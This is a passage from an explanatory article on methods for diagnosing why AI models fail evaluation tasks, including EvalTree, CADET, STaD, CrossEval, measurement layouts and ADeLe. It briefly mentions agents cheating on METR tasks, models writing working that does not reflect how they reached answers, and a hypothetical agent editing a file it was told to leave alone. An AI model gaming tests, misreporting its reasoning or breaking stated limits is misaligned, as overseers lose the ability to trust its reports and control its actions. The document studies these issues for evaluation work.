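4. Working back up, a language model summarises the descriptions within each group to give the group a name.

The software then searches for weaknesses from the top down, testing whether the model's accuracy on each group is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model answers 22 of a group's 50 questions correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly only about 1.6% of the time, so the group counts as weak. With 4 correct answers out of 10, the probability is 17%, so the result is inconclusive. The software reports a weak group only if all its large enough subgroups are also weak. If a model does badly on algebra but well on the basic arithmetic operations within it, the software searches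 further down and may report only abstract algebra.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse shapes. To check whether EvalTree finds real weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues invented results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. EvalTree generally recovered them better than two earlier methods did. In another experiment, training data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found raised a model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general. However, the software runs many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so among 200 groups where a model's true accuracy equals the threshold, about ten would look weak by chance at the usual 5% level.

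The failures in a weak group can have unrelated causes, such as misreading, an algebra slip or a rejected format. EvalTree would not detect this, because it uses only the questions and the marks, not the wrong answers themselves. Moayeri and colleagues took their skill names from GPT-4o's solutions rather than from the tested model's, and another model may solve the same problem differently. Skills also tend to occur together, so a low score on one may reflect a weakness in another. Moayeri and colleagues therefore turned single steps into separate questions, asked each one five times and counted contradictory answers. Skills with lower slice accuracy tended to produce more contradictions, but the correlation of −0.675 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

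Zeng and colleagues found a group of requests whose label was misleading in a different way. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models at "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". Many of these requests were toxic, and voters preferred models that complied with them to GPT-4, which refused.

A model's written working may not show why it failed, because the model can reach an answer one way and then write steps that seem to lead there. A mistake in, say, the fourth step would then be a mistake in the explanation, and correcting it might not change the answer. A better test is to supply a correct fourth step and see whether the answer improves.

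### From a pattern to a claim

Suppose an assistant agent plans trips for travellers who tell it at the start that they must arrive by six in the evening. After forty steps of comparing flights and hotels, it often books a flight that lands at nine. An evaluator who has read twenty such transcripts could describe the problem in very specific or very general terms.

She could say that the agent ignores arrival times when booking flights. This explanation fits every case but predicts only more late flights, which she already knew about. She could also say that the agent lacks common sense, which fits every case too, but would fit almost any other failure as well. If the agent then planned a flawless wedding, a defender could reply that weddings must not need the sort of common sense it lacks. Results can't support the claim if none could count against it.

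A claim between these extremes is that the agent fails to apply a limit that someone stated once, many steps before the decision it affects. This covers tasks that have nothing to do with travel, and it could turn out to be false. It also has rivals. The agent may be bad at converting times between zones, or it may treat every limit as a preference to weigh against price. Each explanation makes a prediction about a different task:

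| Explanation | New task | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Loses track of early limits | A long programming job in which the user names, at the start, one file that must not change | Edits the file, but stops doing so if the user repeats the rule just before the edit |
| Converts times badly | Single questions about arrival times in other time zones | Gets many wrong, even though nothing has to be remembered |
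| Treats limits as preferences | A short shopping task with a strict budget and a tempting item just above it | Buys the item, even with the budget in the previous message |

The evaluator can decide how general to make the claim by starting with the narrowest version that covers her cases and widening it one feature at a time, from arrival times to budgets, then to rules about files. EvalTree's rule for reporting a group also applies here. If the agent breaks early limits on times and budgets but respects those on files, the claim should leave out files. She should also set aside half of her transcripts before reading any, form the explanation from the other half, and check whether it fits the unread half.

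### Why models fail on long tasks

People also do worse on longer tasks, but models' performance drops more, and METR's time horizon relies on this difference. "Bad at long tasks" describes the pattern but doesn't explain it, because length itself doesn't make a model fail. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a 2026 post by a researcher with experience at METR, lists five properties of long tasks that might cause the failures.

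- Long tasks are less well defined, so they need judgement. A one-minute programming task may be a ten-line function with an obvious right answer, while an eight-hour one involves many decisions about design.
- They need more specialised knowledge. METR avoids long tasks that are just several short ones in a row, and many of those it uses involve cryptography or machine learning. The author doubts that this explains METR's results, since models know these fields well, but thinks it may matter more elsewhere.
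- They take more steps, and a model has a small chance of failing at random on each.
- They produce long transcripts unlike anything in the model's training. A model that sees its own earlier mistakes in the transcript may also become more likely to make new ones, an effect known as self-conditioning.
- They require the model to manage time and resources. Models often misjudge how long their work takes, or persist with an approach that is failing. The author considers this explanation neglected.

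The idea of random failures is the easiest to turn into numbers. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of a task, and the model's 50% time horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length T is

$$S(T) = 2^{-T/h}$$

A model with a horizon of ten hours should then complete 71% of five-hour tasks and 25% of twenty-hour tasks. But a single risk per hour can't explain METR's data, in which agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on and their time horizons differ between fields. Random failures could still be part of the explanation. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents will fail the hard ones early, and the attempts still running later will mostly be at easier tasks. The overall failure rate would then fall even if the risk within each task stayed constant. The hours also measure how long a human expert takes, and an agent may need many steps for something a person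 does quickly.

The author argues that simple versions of the self-conditioning idea have the same problem, since they predict that failures become more frequent as mistakes accumulate. The security transcripts give some support to more than one explanation. B2 and B3 became less coherent as their transcripts grew, as one would expect if long transcripts are the problem, while A4's constant changes of approach look more like poor time management.

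An evaluator can separate the five by changing one feature of a long task and leaving the others alone:

| Explanation | Change to the task | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement | Replace a loose brief with an exact specification and tests that the model can run | Success rises although the task is as long as before |
| Missing knowledge | Add a guide to the specialist method | Success rises, and mistakes that used to recur at the same step disappear |
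| Random failures | None; repeat the same task many times | The first mistake comes at a different step on each attempt |
| Long transcripts | Restart the model halfway with a short, accurate summary of its work | It does better on the remaining steps than with the full transcript |
| Poor use of time | Tell the model when to abandon an approach | Success rises although the total time is the same |

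Some of these changes could help for more than one reason. An exact specification also reduces how much the model has to plan, and a summary removes old mistakes as well as shortening the transcript. To separate the effects of mistakes and length, the evaluator could restart the model with a transcript of the original length in which she has corrected the mistakes. She could also give the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs, so that it only has to carry out the steps, and then vary the number of steps.

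Attempts to answer such questions from existing results have had little success so far. One analyst used METR's data to study why agents do much better on some software tasks than on others that take people equally long. The analyst gave GPT-5.4 access to each task and had it rate about 25 features, mostly with a yes or no. These included whether the task resembled the models' training, whether an agent could check its own score with little effort, and whether known methods were enough to solve the task. The analyst then measured how far four recent models' success rates on each task departed from what the task's length predicted, and looked for features that explained the difference.

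The three features that the analyst had chosen in advance as the most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the wrong direction. In a larger set of features, also chosen in advance, only the sufficiency of known methods reached statistical significance, narrowly and on just one of three measures.

The analyst thinks these features may still matter. Nearly all of METR's tasks are software tasks that a program can mark, so they may not vary enough to reveal much. GPT-5.4 rated the tasks without seeing model solutions, and its yes-or-no ratings are crude for something like closeness to training. METR counts cheating as failure, which may have hidden real effects. The estimates of how long people take are also imperfect. The analyst still thinks that agents are better at some kinds of tasks than others, and guesses that they do best on tasks close to their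 training and on tasks where they can improve a solution in small steps.

The features also overlap. A task whose score is easy to check may also resemble what the models were trained on, and an evaluator who compares only existing tasks can't easily tell which of the two helps. If she writes her own tasks, she can make pairs that differ in one feature, for example by giving two agents the same programming problem and letting only one see its score.

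## Testing explanations by supplying intermediate answers

An evaluator can also change a task by doing one of its steps for the model. Suppose a model sees several pictures of the same street and has to put them in the order they were taken. If it gets the order wrong, it may be poor at ordering events, or it may have misjudged which way one of the cameras was facing. The evaluator tells it the correct directions and asks again. If the model now gets the order right, it can order events well enough, and it failed before because it misjudged the directions.

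Working out the camera directions is a prerequisite here, meaning that a later step needs its result. A failure is a cascading error if the model could have done the step had an earlier step been right. It is an intrinsic deficit if the model still fails after the evaluator has correctly supplied every listed prerequisite. Both produce the same wrong order, but the targeted test should cover judging camera angles if the failure is a cascading error and ordering events if it is an intrinsic deficit.

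### Why observation is not enough

A step that usually fails when the task fails may not be the cause. Suppose the model misjudges a camera's direction in 50 of its 60 failures. The pictures in those 50 cases may be dark, which would make every step hard, and correcting the camera directions would then fix very few of those failures. Testing each step separately doesn't identify the cause either, because it measures how often the model fails at a step but not how much the final answer depends on that step.

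People who label transcripts face the same problem. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, counts an error as cascading only if the current step was sound given what it inherited, used the faulty earlier result, and would probably have come out right if that result had been correct. The rule is sensible, but labellers have to guess whether the last condition holds, because nobody ran the model with the correct result. An evaluator can test it by supplying that result and running the model again.

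### CADET

In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) at Google and Stanford turned this idea into a benchmark called CADET. It tests multimodal models, which take in images and video as well as text, on ten tasks, such as counting notes in sheet music, finding the way through a maze and explaining what caused an event in a traffic video. The team split these into 46 unit tasks that each target one capability, and human raters produced more than 33,000 questions for them.

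For each task the team drew a dependency graph, with an arrow from one unit task to another if the second needs the result of the first. In the dice task, the model must add up the numbers on the top faces of some dice, so it has to detect the dice, recognise each die's top face, count the dots on that face and add the counts. An arrow runs from recognising the top face to counting its dots, and arrows run from all three earlier steps to the sum.

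The evaluator can put each prerequisite in one of three states by adding a correct answer to the prompt, adding a wrong answer, or adding nothing. Correct answers come with boxes or paths drawn on the image where these help. For most unit tasks, the wrong answers are random choices from the plausible ones, so a count of 5 might become 4 or 7 but not 20. If a stands for the state of all the prerequisites of a unit task X, the model's capability on X is

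$$\text{Cap}(X; a) = P(X \text{ correct} \mid do(\text{all prerequisites of } X = a))$$

The "do" is standard notation for a state that an experimenter has set rather than merely observed. The three states give three measures:

- Natural capability (NC) is accuracy with nothing supplied.
- Intrinsic capability (IC) is accuracy with every prerequisite supplied correctly.
- Resilience capability (RC) is accuracy with every prerequisite supplied wrongly.

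The model's total error, 1 − NC, then splits into two parts. Supplying correct prerequisites removes IC − NC, which Hu and colleagues attribute to cascading errors, and leaves 1 − IC.

The experiment covered 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The averages below cover the 30 unit tasks that have prerequisites. In "cognitive" tasks, the model works on facts it has already extracted, for example by counting, adding or finding a cause.

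| Type of unit task | Nothing supplied (NC) | Correct answers (IC) | Wrong answers (RC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Supplying correct prerequisites removed 54% of the models' errors on cognitive tasks, compared with 25% on spatial tasks and 28% on temporal ones, and raised the cognitive scores above the other two. Many of the cognitive errors therefore came from wrong facts rather than faulty reasoning, although an evaluator who saw only the unaided scores would conclude that reasoning was the models' main weakness.

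The size of the gain also depends on how much help a task receives. In the published graphs, cognitive unit tasks have 2.7 prerequisites on average and spatial ones have 1.7, so some of the difference in their gains may come from supplying more answers for cognitive tasks. The number of answers can't explain the difference between cognitive and temporal tasks, since temporal tasks average 2.6.

Separating the earlier steps from the reasoning also helps explain why models score differently. Unaided, GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 on cognitive tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.48. When given correct answers to the prerequisite steps, both scored 0.84. A developer who wanted to improve Gemini on these tasks would therefore do better to work on the earlier steps than on the reasoning itself.

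### Which prerequisite matters

IC shows what happens when the evaluator supplies everything at once. To find out which prerequisite matters, Hu and colleagues change one at a time and compute two scores. Let p_all be the accuracy on the final task with all prerequisites correct, and p_none the accuracy with nothing supplied. For a single prerequisite i, let p_without be the accuracy with all the others supplied but not i, and p_only the accuracy with i alone supplied. Then

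$$N_i = \max\left\{0, \frac{p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{all}}}\right\} \qquad S_i = \max\left\{0, \frac{p_{\text{only}} - p_{\text{none}}}{1 - p_{\text{none}}}\right\}$$

The N-Score measures how necessary i is, as the share of successes that become failures when the evaluator leaves i out. The S-Score measures how sufficient i is, as the share of failures that become successes when the evaluator supplies i alone.

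In the picture-ordering task, supplying the camera viewpoints alone raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65. The S-Score is therefore (0.65 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or about 0.52, which means that supplying the viewpoints removed just over half of the failures. The model's accuracy was lowest on a different step, judging whether things in the scene had interacted, so an evaluator who picked the weakest step would have built the wrong test.

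Both scores are lower bounds, because a hint can also make an attempt fail that would otherwise have succeeded. In this example, 27 of 100 attempts succeed without the hint. Suppose the hint fixes 45 of the 73 failures but causes 7 of the successes to fail. Accuracy with the hint is still 65%, so the S-Score is 0.52, although the hint fixed 62% of the failures. You can't tell from the accuracies alone how many attempts changed in each direction.

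Across CADET, supplying only the prerequisite with the highest S-Score gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. If the same runs were used both to choose the best prerequisite and to measure its gain, this figure is probably somewhat high, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. The choice of prerequisite still made a large difference in tasks with many prerequisites (5.25 on average), where the one with the highest S-Score gave 76% of the full gain and the one with the lowest unaided accuracy gave only 36%. Prerequisites also ranked similarly by S-Score across models, with an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.72.

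The effect of supplying an intermediate answer depends on whether the answers to the other prerequisites are correct, missing or wrong. In the task of counting musical notes, supplying the correct answer to any one prerequisite alone fixed 51% to 59% of failures, while leaving one out when the others were correct turned 4% to 16% of successes into failures. The prerequisites seem to overlap, so that any one of them provides much of the benefit. Wrong answers did more harm than missing ones: one wrong answer among correct ones turned 27% to 73% of successes into failures. One correct answer among wrong ones fixed at most 2% of failures, so an evaluator who ran only that last experiment would have concluded that none of the prerequisites mattered.

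For a task with k prerequisites, trying every combination of the three states takes 3ᵏ runs per question. The traffic task has six prerequisites, so it would take 729 runs. Computing the N- and S-Scores above takes only 2 + 2k runs, or 14 for the traffic task.

### When hints help for the wrong reason

As expected, supplying wrong intermediate answers lowered all 12 models' accuracy on perception and spatial tasks. On cognitive tasks, however, wrong answers helped every model except GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and average accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.45.

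Every supplied answer comes with its question, and the question itself is a hint. A model that reads "Which face of this die is on top?" learns that it should look for the top face, even if the answer beside the question is wrong. Hu and colleagues tested this on two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, by supplying the questions without answers:

| What the two models received | Average accuracy |
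|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 |
| Questions only | 0.58 |
| Questions with correct answers | 0.71 |
| The same, with drawings on the image | 0.74 |

About a quarter of the full gain (0.05 of 0.21) came from the questions alone. The questions help with planning, so an evaluator who counts this part of the gain as cascading error overstates how often an earlier step went wrong. On cognitive tasks, the two models gained 0.33 from full help and at most 0.06 from the questions alone. Most of the gain on these tasks came from the answers, but the questions could account for all of the small benefit these models got from wrong answers.

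The problem is more serious in one task, where the model follows movement rules for many steps, alternately stating its position and its next action. For questions about the action, a history of wrong answers raised accuracy by 12 points at the first step and by 30 points from step 14 on. From step 14 on, a correct history raised accuracy by the same amount, so IC − NC can't measure cascading errors there. For questions about the position, wrong answers added at most 6 points and correct ones added far more. An evaluator should therefore compare IC with RC as well as with NC before blaming an earlier step.

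A hint can also reveal the final answer. In CADET's maze task, the question at every step is which of several openings is the exit, so the answer to any earlier step is also the answer to the last one. Hu and colleagues left those answers out and drew the path so far on the image instead. Leaks are harder to spot when the hint only narrows the options. One check is to give the hints to a model without the original image or question and see whether it can still answer.

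### STaD

In CADET, people wrote the questions and drew the graphs. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026), a project at IBM, used a language model to do this work for existing text benchmarks. The "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits a problem into steps and solves each one. It then writes new versions of the problem that reveal the result of the first step, the first two steps, and so on, stopping before the last. The team keeps a problem only if the teacher can solve every version.

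The measure is the smallest number of revealed steps at which the tested model succeeds:

$$k = \min\{\,j : \text{the model is correct when the first } j \text{ steps are supplied}\,\}$$

A k of 0 means that the model needs no help, and the team sets k to −1 if no amount of help works.

An and colleagues use a school problem as an example. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model must calculate how much she earns. It has to add 3 and 4, subtract 7 from 16 and multiply 9 by 2, which gives $18. If the model fails, the evaluator tells it that Janet uses seven eggs a day. If it fails again, the evaluator adds that nine eggs are left to sell. If it then answers correctly, k is 2, and An and colleagues conclude that the model can multiply but cannot subtract when it must also multiply.

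Because the hints accumulate, k gives little information about the steps before the last hint. Once the model has been told that nine eggs are left, it no longer needs the fact that Janet uses seven. The result therefore suggests that the model failed at the subtraction, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the addition. Supplying only one step at a time, as in CADET, would test that.

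The team tested six small models on school mathematics, harder competition mathematics and calculations with dates and times. Models with similar totals often needed different help. On the time problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 31.8% and Granite-3.3-8B scored 32.5%. Among 65 scheduling problems that required the same combination of skills, however, 23% defeated the Qwen model even with every hint, compared with 8% for the Granite model. The differences were larger on 61 problems that combined converting units with adding or subtracting lengths of time:

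| Model | Solved alone | Solved with hints | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 59% | 28% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 10% | 59% | 31% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 21% | 79% | 0% |

Llama-3.2-3B and Granite-3.3-2B each solved 10% of these problems alone, but hints helped Granite solve the others almost twice as often as they helped Llama. The model always has to do the last step itself, so Llama may never have solved some problems because it had trouble with that step, including writing the answer in the required format.

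An and colleagues also tested whether the models had succeeded because of the new wording rather than the supplied results. They took problems that three of the models had failed, chose the hint level at which each model succeeded, and replaced the numbers in the hints with an empty placeholder. Accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 11.8%. Because of how the team selected the problems and hints, the models had to score 0% without hints and 100% with the original ones. The drop shows that the numbers mattered, but it can't rule out a leak, because any leaked information would be in those numbers, and each correct number also leaves less of the problem to solve.

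About 11.8% of the failures disappeared when the problem was laid out differently, with no new information. The models always chose their most probable next token, so chance variation between runs can't explain this. STaD also counts a problem as solvable with hints if any of the hinted versions succeeds, which gives the model several extra attempts with different wording. Sensitivity to phrasing therefore probably caused some of the failures that looked like missing skills.

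Switching the teacher to Claude Opus 4.6 had a moderate effect. On average, 3.7 of each model's five most common sticking points stayed the same. Keeping only problems that the teacher could solve in every version also removed many hard ones. In competition mathematics, this left 773 of 1,324 problems, and Granite-3.3-8B scored 46% on them, compared with 37% on the full set.

### Skills that pass alone and fail together

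An and colleagues found that some skills that looked sound when tested separately often failed inside a longer problem. They suggest that models struggle to order steps, keep track of intermediate results or reconcile constraints from different steps. But errors on the individual steps are a simpler explanation, which should be considered first. The models correctly answered 42% to 71% of questions about lengths of time when tested on that skill alone. A model that gets each of five steps right 70% of the time, independently, will complete all five only 17% of the time, even if it has no special difficulty combining them.

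*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) allows for this by joining two school mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. It defines the gap as

$$\Delta = S_{\text{comp}} - S_1 \times S_2$$

S₁ and S₂ are the model's scores on the two sets of separate problems, and S_comp is its score on the joined problems. A model that scores 90% on each set should get 81% of the pairs right if its errors are independent. If it gets only 60%, the gap between S_comp and S₁ × S₂ is −21 points, and joining the problems is causing extra errors. Cheaper models did about as well as the others on the original problems, but their scores fell much further on the joined ones.

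Researchers had noticed such failures earlier. As Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, recount, Press and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-3 models often knew two facts but could not answer a question that required both. A model might know who wrote a book and when that author was born, yet fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap. As a proportion, it is

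$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with both parts right but the combination wrong}}{\text{questions with both parts right}}$$

This measure is more direct than comparing averages because it includes only questions for which the model has shown that it can do each part. When Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test on newer models, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, although most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes. Reasoning models did better, with a gap of 18% for o4-mini, which could first write out its working, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which answered at once. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in combining facts without writing out intermediate steps, and an evaluator who prevents the model from writing them out may find a gap that hardly matters in normal use.

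Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, looked at broader skills. Their benchmark, CrossEval, has 100 prompts for each of seven skills, such as coding, reasoning and image recognition, and for each of seven pairs of skills. GPT-4o rated the answers of 17 models from 2024, using examples that experts had already scored. In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two skills in a pair differed by more than three points. The model's score on the pair was lower than both individual scores in 38 of these cases, and between them but closer to the lower one in the other 20. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 56.8 on reasoning, 51.0 on image recognition and 49.9 on tasks that needed both.

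The count of 38 is weaker evidence than it appears, because independent errors would also push a combined score below both of its parts. The formula for the gap can't correct for this, since CrossEval's scores are average ratings, not success rates. The prompts for pairs were also mostly different from those for the individual parts, and they may have been harder despite the team's efforts to match them.

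A second experiment comes closer to testing cause. Zhong and colleagues wrote instructions meant to raise one skill at a time. Instructions for image recognition raised Claude 3 Haiku's score on that skill by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, while its score on tasks that need both skills rose by 4.6. Instructions for reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points and lowered image recognition by 1.0, and the combined score fell by 3.5. Both times, the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker skill, image recognition. The experiment covered only two models and the scores changed by only a few points, so the finding needs to be repeated on current systems.

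The CrossEval result is compatible with CADET's finding that the weakest prerequisite was rarely the one worth fixing. Every CrossEval prompt for a pair needs both skills, so a weakness in either will lower the score. A prerequisite in CADET is a single step, which the model may be able to work around or which may have little influence on the final answer. An evaluator can reasonably suspect the weakest skill first, but still has to supply its result and see whether performance on the task improves.

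### The graph and the model

All of these methods begin with someone's account of how to do the task, which may be incomplete. Suppose an evaluator studying the ledger lists two steps, reading the amounts and adding them, but forgets that some lines are refunds. A model that overlooks refunds will still get the total wrong when she supplies every amount. She will then record an intrinsic deficit in adding, although the model can add correctly. Hu and colleagues don't claim that their graphs are complete. Their scores correctly measure how the model performs when given the listed answers, but how an evaluator labels the remaining error depends on which steps were listed.

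The model may also skip the steps entirely. Khandelwal and Pavlick used a technique that translates a model's internal state into words at each stage of its processing. When a small Llama 3 model had to translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared inside the model before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even when the year was right. The technique could miss information that the model stores in another form, but a second technique gave similar results.

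If a model goes straight from film to year, an evaluator who supplies the director's name is giving it a different route rather than repairing a broken step. An improvement then shows that the model can get from director to year, but not that it had failed to identify the director.

A diagnosis of one model can also be wrong for a newer model on the same task. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) studied agents on long security tasks, using checkpoints to see where attempts stopped and then changing the task to test the suspected obstacle. Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before a checkpoint at which the agent observes the state of the system. Gemini 3.7 usually passed that checkpoint but often failed later. A hint that removed the older model's obstacle would do little for the newer one, so evaluators have to repeat the experiment for each model they want to diagnose.

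## Estimating capabilities from results on many tasks

Supplying intermediate answers requires new runs for every task and every model. Evaluators often already have a model's results on thousands of questions, and they can use statistics to extract some of the same information from those results. Someone first rates each question's demands, meaning how much of each capability it requires. A program then finds the capability levels that best account for the model's successes and failures. One question can demand a lot of arithmetic, a little knowledge and no spatial ability, whereas EvalTree groups questions by a single description of each.

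### The success curve

Suppose that ability θ and demand d are on the same scale. Evaluators usually assume that the chance of success follows a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - d)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's demand succeeds half the time. The slope a sets how sharply the success rate rises as ability increases relative to demand. With a slope of 1, a model succeeds on 73% of tasks one level below its ability and 27% of tasks one level above it.

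Most tasks demand more than one capability, so the evaluator also needs a rule for combining them. Take a model with an arithmetic ability of 3 and an ability of 2 at keeping a running total. A ledger demands 2 of arithmetic and 3 of tracking, so the model has one level to spare on arithmetic and falls one level short on tracking. Its chance of success depends on the rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of success |
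|---|---|---|
| The model needs both, and each can fail independently | 0.73 × 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Only the worst shortfall counts | σ(−1) | 0.27 |
| Both count, the shortfall more heavily | σ(−0.43) | 0.39 |
| Strength in one fully offsets weakness in the other | σ(0) | 0.50 |

The figure of 0.39 comes from a formula in Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Let m_k be the model's ability minus the demand on capability k, and K the number of capabilities that the task requires. Leaving out a constant, the formula is

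$$z = -\frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{-\tau m_k}\right)$$

and the chance of success is σ(z). As τ approaches zero, the formula turns into a plain average of the margins, and as τ grows, it approaches the weakest-link rule. The table uses a τ of 1.

The choice of rule can change a diagnosis. Suppose the evaluator knows from other tasks that the model's arithmetic is at level 3, and she sees it solve half of these ledgers. She would put its tracking ability at 2 if strengths offset weaknesses, but at about 3.8 if the model needs both capabilities independently. The multiplying rule seems right for ledgers, since good arithmetic can't restore a total the model has lost. Other capabilities do compensate for each other. Someone who forgets appointments, for example, can get by with careful planning.

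### Why demands must vary separately

Suppose that the company's longer ledgers also contain larger amounts, so that the demands on arithmetic and tracking are always equal. Under the averaging rule with a slope of 1, the chance of success is then

$$P = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta_1 + \theta_2}{2} - d\right)$$

The formula uses only the sum of the two abilities, so a model with abilities of 3 and 2 gets the same results as one with 1 and 4, and testing on more ledgers can't distinguish them. The multiplying rule helps only a little. It still gives the same prediction if the two abilities swap values, and its predictions for abilities of 3 and 2 differ from those for 2.5 and 2.5 by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

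The evaluator has to add tasks that depend mainly on one of the two abilities. She could write long ledgers whose amounts are all 1 or 2, which require tracking but hardly any arithmetic, and single sums with large numbers, which require arithmetic but no tracking. If each kind makes a demand of 3, a model with an arithmetic ability of 3 and a tracking ability of 2 will solve about 50% of the sums and 27% of the simple ledgers. If the two abilities are swapped, the percentages will be reversed. Under the averaging rule, one kind of new task is enough in principle, because results on the original ledgers already give the sum of the abilities. Using both kinds lets her check whether the rule holds.

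### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues used this principle to infer a lack of object permanence. Their method uses a measurement layout, a diagram that links the features of each task to the capabilities and biases of the system under test, with an equation for each link. The evaluator writes the equations from her knowledge of the tasks. A program then starts with a wide range of possible capability and bias profiles and gives more weight to those that predict the system's actual results. This produces a range of plausible values for each capability, which the evaluator can use with the same equations to predict results on new tasks.

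Burden and colleagues first tried this on the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents looked for a reward in a simulated arena. They used the results of 68 entrants on 69 tasks, along with each reward's size and its distance and direction from the agent. Their layout contained navigation, vision, a preference for left or right, and random noise. It multiplied the chance of success at navigation by the chance of success at vision, because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from moving well.

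An entrant called Juohmaru succeeded on 54% of tasks and failed more as rewards became smaller and more distant. The program estimated its navigation ability at 2.5 on a scale up to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Another entrant, sparklemotion, succeeded on 36%, but its failures did not follow the features of the tasks, and the program estimated low abilities and more noise for it. When the team held back a fifth of the tasks, the layout predicted the results better than the agent's overall success rate did, at least for agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks. Agents outside that range pass or fail so consistently that there is little variation to predict.

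Nobody knew the true abilities of those entrants, so the team invented 30 agents for a second study and split into two groups. One group chose each agent's abilities and simulated its results on tests of object permanence. The other group tried to infer the abilities from the results alone and described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did particularly well with agents that had object permanence but a specific weakness elsewhere, the case that matters most when explaining a failure.

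The mistakes are just as useful. The second group did not recognise agents that imitated object permanence with a simple strategy, such as going to where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tests with cups. The layout had no entry for the type of test, and the cup tests were the only ones without platforms, so the program rated the agent as lacking object permanence and bad at platforms.

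The typical error in estimating object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 across the 13 that the first group had built entirely from features in the layout. The method can therefore distinguish well among listed causes, but it tends to attribute failures to a listed cause when they come from an unlisted one.

### ADeLe

Writing a layout takes expert knowledge of a particular set of tasks. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) instead uses general scales that apply to any question in text. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), introduced the method, and *Nature* published the final article in April 2026. ADeLe works in four steps.

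1. Experts write a rubric for each of 18 scales, running from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three sample questions for each level. Eleven scales cover cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are for things that make a question harder without demanding more of any capability, namely how unusual it is and how long it takes. Ten easy sums marked as one item, for instance, need no more arithmetic than one easy sum, but offer ten chances to slip.
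2. A language model, GPT-4o, uses the rubrics to label every question. The preprint covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which makes 289,944 labels. A nineteenth number records how hard it is to guess the answer.
3. The evaluator runs a model on the questions and draws a success curve for each scale. At each level she uses only questions that demand no more than that level on every other scale. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, and the 18 abilities together form its profile.
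4. To predict results on new questions, a simple program learns from the model's past results how its success depends on the 19 numbers.

The third step left 3,785 natural science questions for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that if someone added 500 copies of the level 5 questions, the score would fall below 40% but the ability would still be 4.3. This is the main advantage of an ability over a score, which depends on how many hard questions the benchmark includes.

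However, the selection in the third step does not fully isolate a capability. A question at level 4 in science may also demand level 4 in logic, so a model that reasons poorly can appear to know little science. The risk is greatest for scales whose levels are strongly correlated across the questions. For example, the scale for forming concepts and abstractions had correlations above 0.8 with two others.

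#### What the benchmarks demand

The labels also show why a low benchmark score is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. The Civil Service Examination questions in the AGIEval collection are supposed to measure logical reasoning, but they also make considerable demands on nearly every other scale, apart from spatial reasoning and verbal expression, so a model could fail them for many reasons. By contrast, the demands of TimeQA and two other tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range that the tests can hardly distinguish a moderate ability from a high one.

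Most of the benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so an evaluator who suspects a weakness in either will learn little from existing scores, however many she collects.

#### Profiles and predictions

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that write out their reasoning were stronger at mathematics, logic and picking out relevant information. They also did better at understanding other minds, but that result is based on only about 300 questions.

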